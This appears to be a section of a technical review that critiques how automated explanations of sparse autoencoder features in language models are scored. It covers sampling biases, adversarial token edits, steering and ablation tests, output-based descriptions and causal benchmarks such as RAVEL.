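Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, changed how sparse autoencoders are trained to favour interpretable features. They gave more weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions with high variance, because they treat high variance as a sign that a dimension has a single meaning. Explanation scores rose in all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, by 0.8 to 6.9 points (3.8 on average). A weaker version of the weighting raised scores by an average of 1.4 points and lowered them in two layers.

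This gain is less suspect than SAEExplainer's gain in generative accuracy because the training did not use the explanation score. Cui and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with known features, and it recovered them better than an ordinary SAE when many were active at once. That suggests a real improvement. But a dictionary that gives some dimensions less weight could also score higher by leaving out what is hard to explain. Comparing the two dictionaries' unweighted reconstruction errors on the language model would help rule this out.

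A more flexible encoder can raise scores too. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaces the usual one-layer encoder with a small network that has a hidden layer. The median F1 score of 500 randomly chosen features was 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for an ordinary SAE. The new encoder may detect the original network's concepts more accurately, or it may compute patterns that are easy to describe but that the original network doesn't use. Training the same encoder on a network with random weights would help distinguish these possibilities.

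### Choices made by the evaluator

Before any scoring, the evaluator decides which features to include. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of a million, and 2,061 passed the filters described earlier. Of these, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, which is 65% of the features that qualified but only 13% of those sampled. The excluded features may be interpretable too, but the 65% alone gives too favourable a picture of the dictionary. An evaluator could report how many features qualified and also calculate a cautious average by scoring each excluded feature at 0.5, as if by guessing.

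Scores also depend on which activating texts are chosen. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scores the neurons of a network designed to be interpretable. GPT-4o-mini classifies 20 texts per neuron, ten that activate the neuron and ten that do not, with the activating texts sampled in proportion to their activation strength. Suppose 90% of a neuron's activating texts have a strength of 1 and 10% have a strength of 10. The strong texts would then make up about 53% of the activating texts in the test, instead of 10%.

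The network's neurons scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.667 for those in an ordinary network of the same width. Both networks went through the same test, so most of the gap is probably real. But both average scores might be lower if every activating text had an equal chance of being selected.

Random sampling, by contrast, can make scores too low. Cunningham and colleagues, whose scores fell when they tested only on random fragments, point out that small random samples tend to underestimate the true correlation for heavy-tailed features. These samples often miss the rare large activations, which affect the correlation most. Scoring weak, medium and strong activations separately would show how much the choice of texts matters.

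Detection scores vary with the corpus, so an evaluator could also try several corpora and report the one with the best score, though this is not a documented practice. Choosing one corpus before scoring and using it for every dictionary prevents such selection.

Tuning a new metric to match an old one can make both look better supported than they are. *CE-Bench* (2025) adds a contrastive score and an independence score, then subtracts a penalty based on sparsity. It chooses the penalty size that gives the best agreement with existing results. Some of the agreement therefore comes from this tuning and isn't independent support for either metric. A fairer check would set the penalty using some dictionaries and measure the agreement on others.

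### Small changes to the text

Someone can write an input text on which a high-scoring explanation fails, although they can't raise the explanation's score by doing so. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed single words or tokens in short texts and measured how many of the most active features stayed the same.

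Li and colleagues first had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, and none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. Some change is reasonable, because a feature for a particular word should stop firing when that word is gone. But they measured the features after adding the prompt "The previous sentence is about", which should make the exact wording less important.

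In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, searching for the single token that would change the features most reduced the overlap with the original features to between 20% and 30%. The search could also change more than 60% of the individual features it targeted, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. It consistently failed to activate the least active features, probably because many of them never fire on any text.

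The network's own activations changed much less. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on those activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the changes, the share of texts the classifiers missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, so much of the instability seems to come from the dictionary. But a classifier for one broad property could miss finer changes in meaning, and the tokens found by the search are not necessarily synonyms.

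Li and colleagues were also able to switch off features that had clear, consistent explanations on Neuronpedia. An ordinary detection test would not reveal this weakness, because it contains no altered texts. An explanation such as "harmful requests" could score almost perfectly even if the feature fails to activate on a harmful request with one changed word. The test would show how often this happens if it included copies of the activating texts with synonyms or other small edits. Li and colleagues suggest that their attacks could help identify and filter out unreliable features.

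## Testing whether an explanation describes what a feature causes

Someone who wants to steer a network, or to know why it produced a particular word, needs to know what a feature does to the network. Most of the scores so far test only what activates the feature. Papers call several kinds of test "causal" or "faithful", and these tests answer three different questions:

| Question | | Test |
|---|---|---|
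| Triggering | Does text that fits the explanation make the feature fire? | Write such texts and run them through the network |
| Steering | Does changing the feature change the output as described? | Raise or lower the feature's activation and read what the network writes |
| Reliance | Does the network use the feature this way on ordinary text? | Remove the feature, or swap in its value from another text, where it fires naturally |

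SAEExplainer's training reward is a triggering test, while FADE's faithfulness metric is a steering test.

Steering can overstate how much a network relies on a feature because it can push the feature far beyond its usual range. Suppose a feature at its usual strength raises the logit of "war" by 0.1, which makes the odds of that word about 11% higher. At 50 times that strength, if the effect stayed linear, it would raise the logit by 5 and multiply the odds by almost 150. The network would write about war, although the feature hardly matters in ordinary use. Conversely, removing a feature that the network uses may change nothing if another feature supplies the same information.

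### Four explanations of one feature

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires mainly on text about business and financial competition. When they amplify it, the network writes about war. In ordinary use, the feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An explanation of it can be right about the inputs, the effect, both or neither:

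| | Right about the effect | Wrong about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Right about the inputs** | "Promotes the idea of war in text about business competition" | "Business competition" |
| **Wrong about the inputs** | "War" | "Cooking" |

The explanation "business competition" could get an excellent detection score and still be useless to someone choosing a feature to steer with. The explanation "war" would do well in a steering test but badly in a detection test, because a scorer would wrongly predict that the feature fires on descriptions of battles.

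Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions for each of 100 Gemma 2 2B features, one based on the texts that activate the feature and one on the output tokens it promotes. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. For another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for 13 there was no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both an input test and an output test, so it probably understates how often the two kinds of description disagree.

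### Swapping a neuron's value

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* distinguishes the information a neuron encodes from the information the network uses, and tests OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons against both.

The observational test covered 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences, and the team checked whether the neuron fired on them. The team also collected text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the explanation. Precision was 0.64, as mentioned earlier, but recall was only 0.50, so half of the activating examples did not fit the explanation. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons.

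For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The team counted any activation above zero, so a weak activation outside the explanation lowered recall as much as a strong one.

The intervention test swaps values between two runs of the network. Given "The year after 2023 is", the network predicts 2024. The researchers run this prompt again but give one neuron the value it has on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron represents the year, the network should now predict 2001. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

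This is a demanding test for one neuron, because many neurons may each carry part of the year. The team therefore also swapped groups. They chose four common concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), which together covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations, and built tasks around them, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each task, they swapped between 1% and 100% of a layer's neurons, picking them in one of three ways:

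- by how well OpenAI's explanations linked them to the concept
- by how selectively they fired on the relevant tokens
- at random

On most tasks, neurons picked by their explanations did about as well as neurons picked at random. Picking by explanation did better than random on numbers, but still far worse than picking by activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that fired most selectively accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The explanations mostly failed to identify the neurons that mattered most.

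The comparison somewhat favours the selective neurons, because the team chose them using the tokens in the test, while an explanation such as "numerical values" covers many possible uses. A neuron that detects a number and one that compares two numbers could have the same explanation but matter in different tasks. Even 20% of a GPT-2 XL layer is 1,280 neurons. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the network's behaviour as predicted, so even a perfect explanation of one neuron might have failed this test.

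### Scoring an explanation by the text a feature produces

Paulo and colleagues test steering with an intervention score. They let the network continue a prompt once normally and once with the feature changed. A scorer then measures how much more likely the explanation $z$ is after the changed text than after the normal one:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(z \mid \text{changed text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

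The average is over prompts $x$. Suppose the explanation is "words about reputation", and the scorer gives it a log-probability of −14 after the changed text and −17 after the normal text. That prompt contributes 3 to the average, so the explanation is about 20 times as likely after the changed text as after the normal text.

A strong enough intervention would get a high score for almost any feature. If a random direction made the network repeat "the" forever, the explanation "repeats the word 'the'" would fit perfectly. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same intervention strength, which they define as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's normal and changed predictions:

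$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{normal}} \,\|\, p_{\text{changed}})\big]$$

KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If the network gives two next tokens a probability of 50% each and the intervention shifts these to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.22. At 90% and 10% it is 0.51, and at 99% and 1% it is 1.61. Fixing the activation instead would not make the comparison fair, because two features with the same activation can have very different effects.

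The "reputation" feature mentioned at the start shows why this score is useful. It fires where the likely next words concern reputation. A scorer predicting its activations from text has to work out what the network is about to write, and the feature's detection score was only 0.6. Its effect is easier to explain, because an explainer only has to notice that the changed texts keep mentioning reputation. Paulo and colleagues expect this advantage to matter more as networks become more capable, because the computation that activates a feature may become hard to describe while the feature's effect stays simple.

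They tested the score on features from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Features of the trained dictionary scored higher than those of an untrained one, especially with stronger interventions. The explanations written for the features also scored higher than randomly assigned ones. The score therefore passes two of the checks that a meaningful metric should pass.

Each feature here had two explanations, one written from its inputs and scored by fuzzing, and one written from its effects and scored by intervention. The two scores had a slight negative correlation, so features that were harder to explain by their inputs tended to be a little easier to explain by their effects. Because the scores were for different explanations, the correlation does not show that an explanation with a high fuzzing score tends to be wrong about effects.

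The score can also be too high for vague explanations. If the changed texts discuss companies' reputations, the explanation "business news" may become more likely too. Comparing the explanation with similar but wrong ones would make the test stricter, as hard negatives do for detection.

### Writing explanations from a feature's outputs

If the texts that activate a feature show little about its effect, an explainer needs other evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the usual method, which relies on those texts, with two that start from the model's outputs.

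VocabProj multiplies the feature's decoder vector $v_f$ by the network's unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final activation vector into one logit per token:

$$w = W_U \,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

VocabProj gives the explainer the 50 tokens with the highest values in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. VocabProj covers only the feature's direct path to the output, while TokenChange also includes its effects through later layers.

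Collecting activating texts, the usual method, would take about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and almost 400 times as much as TokenChange for all the MLP features of Gemma 2 2B, even with a small sample of text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then evaluated the explanations with two tests that SAEExplainer's evaluation later reused. The input test checks whether an explanation describes what activates the feature, by comparing the feature's activations on sentences written to fit the explanation and on unrelated ones. The output test checks whether the explanation describes what steering the feature does. A judge uses the explanation to pick out the feature's steered texts from those of two random features, and guessing would be right a third of the time. To produce the steered texts, the network continues prompts such as "I think" with the feature set to two positive and two negative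 values, which the researchers chose to give KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5.

These are the pass rates, in percent, for features from the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B and the residual stream of GPT-2 Small:

| Source of the explanation | Llama, input | Llama, output | GPT-2, input | GPT-2, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
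| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| One explanation from all three kinds of evidence | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| The three explanations joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend two to three points either way. Activating texts are clearly the best single source for the input test. The output methods have no clear advantage on the output test here, although they outperformed activating texts for most of the other sets of features, sometimes by a wide margin.

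Combining the evidence helped most with Gemma 2, where it raised results on both tests by 6 to 10 percentage points over the best single method. In the table, the explanation written from all the evidence gained 6 points on the input test for Llama and 16 for GPT-2, but changed little on the output test. For Llama, joining the three explanations gave the best output result but lowered the input result by 17 points compared with activating texts alone. A sentence generator that also receives a description of the outputs will write some sentences that do not activate the feature.

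The output test is also fairly easy, because the alternatives come from random features. The explanation "conflict" would probably pass the test for the war feature if the other two sets of texts were about recipes and software. Taking the alternatives from features with related effects would test whether the explanation is specific enough.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used the output tokens to search for texts that activate "dead" features, for which Neuronpedia had no activating texts. They activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was just the marker that begins a text and one other token. This shows that these features can fire, but not that the network relies on them, because hardly any ordinary text consists of one token.

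### Do better-explained dictionaries steer better?

Across 90 dictionaries that Wang and colleagues trained on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity, explanation scores correlated weakly with steering performance (Kendall coefficient 0.30). The dictionary with the better explanation score therefore also steers better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

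A language model gave the steered output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a single 0 makes the score 0. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5.

The average steering scores were 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, so most attempts failed on at least one rating. With scores this close to the minimum, good and bad dictionaries can differ only slightly, which may weaken the correlation. The choice of concept may also weaken it. If the judge looked for "business competition" in the output of the feature that promotes war, it would give a 0 even though the feature had a clear effect. A low steering score can therefore mean either that the feature does not steer the output or that its description covers only its inputs.

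The relation also differed between groups of dictionaries, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.54 among those with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520. Each group had only 15 dictionaries, so the negative value could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues then selected features that were likely to steer well. They amplified each feature, measured how much this changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and favoured the features with the largest changes. This selection does not use the explanations at all, but it raised steering scores considerably:

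| Model | All features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.289 |

Some of the increase may be luck, because they tried several subsets of features for each dictionary and kept the one that steered best. An earlier selection method based on output effects reached 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255, so a method without this advantage would probably still have scored higher than no selection.

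According to the paper's abstract, the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishes after selection. The figure behind this claim, −0.07, is the correlation between explanation scores and the percentage gain in steering from selection, not the steering scores of the selected features. Suppose selection raises dictionary A's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and dictionary B's from 0.20 to 0.40. B steers better both before and after selection, but A gains 200% and B only 100%. If B also had the better explanation score, ranking the dictionaries by explanation score would give the same order as ranking them by steering score, before or after selection, but the opposite order to ranking them by gain. The result shows that explanation scores don't predict which dictionaries gain the most, in percentage terms, from selection. Whether they predict how well the selected features steer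 is still an open question.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, infer a feature's likely role from the network's weights, without collecting activating texts or asking a language model for an explanation. They compare the encoder vector with input token vectors to see which tokens would activate the feature, and project the decoder vector onto output tokens, much as VocabProj does.

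They also calculate how the feature affects attention in the next layer. In attention, each position in a text produces a query and a key, and it takes most information from the positions whose keys best match its query. A feature's decoder vector can change either one. If $q_i$ is what feature $i$ adds to a query and $k_j$ is what feature $j$ adds to a key, their contribution to the match in an attention head with $d$ dimensions is

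$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A feature could make the model attend from a pronoun to a name earlier in the sentence without promoting any particular token. An explanation based on output tokens would miss this effect.

The kind of explanation that suits a feature also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers promoted a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. Many early features instead responded to a coherent group of input tokens. These shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose from a layer two-thirds of the way through the network for output tokens and from an early layer for input tokens. The shares are therefore better for comparing layers than for counting features.

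To test the predictions, they removed features on the texts that activated them most strongly. Removing a feature that promotes a token changed that token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a comparison feature of similar size at the same position. The results also supported the predictions about attention. Removing a feature with a predicted effect on queries typically changed the relevant attention by at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature, and for keys the ratio was at least 9.

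Large ratios are expected, because the comparison features were already predicted from the weights to have little effect on those outputs. The experiment does show that the predicted effects occur in the running network. It is also closer to a reliance test than steering is, because the features had values produced by real text. But these were the strongest values recorded, so the effects on typical text are probably smaller.

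### Causal links that decoder similarity misses

A feature can also matter because it affects other features. Decoder vectors with a high cosine similarity add nearly the same direction to the network, so comparing decoders might seem to show which features in one layer cause which features in the next.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pythia-160M in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They looked for triples made up of one feature in the residual stream after layer 7, one in the output of layer 8's MLP, and a target feature in the residual stream after layer 8. Where the first two were active together, they removed the MLP feature and measured the change in the target. They counted an effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its own standard deviations.

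Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88% of these, neither of the first two features had a decoder similarity of 0.7 or more with the target. With a cut-off of 0.4, the same was true of 62%.

High decoder similarity was still a fairly good sign that a link existed, but it was a very poor way to find all the links. When the MLP feature and the target had a similarity of at least 0.7, 70% of the triples had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% overall. The strong effects in this group made up only 2,254 of the 38,125 strong effects, or 6%.

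One reason is that whether the target fires depends on its encoder, not its decoder. Suppose the target needs a total input of more than 1.5, and the residual feature and the MLP feature each supply 1. Together they make it fire at strength 0.5, and removing either one switches it off. Neither feature needs a decoder vector that resembles the target's.

The results for Gemma 3 4B were weaker. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates and found 12,139 strong effects, of which similarity missed 54% at a cut-off of 0.7. They call their findings preliminary. Many triples share features, so the number of independent cases is smaller than the totals. But in both networks, one feature can strongly affect another even when their explanations differ and their decoder vectors are dissimilar, so comparing explanations can miss strong effects.

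### Partly random dictionaries on a causal benchmark

Causal tests need baselines too. The RAVEL benchmark tests whether someone can edit one fact about a subject without changing others. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, the researchers replace some of the network's feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" as it processes a statement about Paris. A successful edit makes the network give Japan as Paris's country but still give French as its language. The RAVEL score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

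With about 160 active features per token, a BatchTopK dictionary with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73, and a fully trained one scored 0.72. With 320 active features, the soft-frozen version reached 0.78. Dictionaries with a completely frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, and one with a frozen encoder scored 0.63.

The lower scores are less impressive than they look because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, failing to change the intended fact but leaving all the others alone. The frozen decoders beat that baseline by between a third and a little over half as much as the trained dictionary did. The soft-frozen decoder is the more serious challenge, but its output vectors can still move a long way towards useful directions, as explained earlier.

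Part of the success may also come from the editing procedure. RAVEL trains a mask that selects which features to transfer from "Tokyo" to "Paris". With tens of thousands of features available, training may produce a combination that works even if no single feature stands for "country". A high RAVEL score therefore shows that the dictionary and the mask together can edit facts, but not that the individual features are meaningful. It also does not test the features' explanations, because the procedure never uses them.

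### Choosing a causal test

The right test depends on the claim someone wants to make, and each one needs its own comparison:

| Claim | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Text about war activates the feature | Write new texts about war and measure the feature | Similar texts that are not about war |
| Amplifying the feature makes the network write about war | Steer at a fixed KL divergence and match the output to the explanation | Features with related effects, at the same strength |
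| The feature helps the network predict "war" in ordinary text | Remove it where it fires naturally, including where it fires weakly | Another feature of similar size at the same position |
| The feature carries the year in a calculation | Swap in its value from a text with a different year | Randomly chosen features |
| One feature activates another | Remove the first and measure the second | The usual variation of the second feature |
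| A dictionary keeps different facts separate | Edit one fact and check the others, as in RAVEL | Partly random dictionaries and an edit that changes nothing |

For the claim about ordinary text, a positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one. If removing the feature makes "war" less likely, the network was using the feature. If nothing changes, another feature with a similar effect may have compensated, so researchers should also remove such features before concluding that the explanation is wrong.
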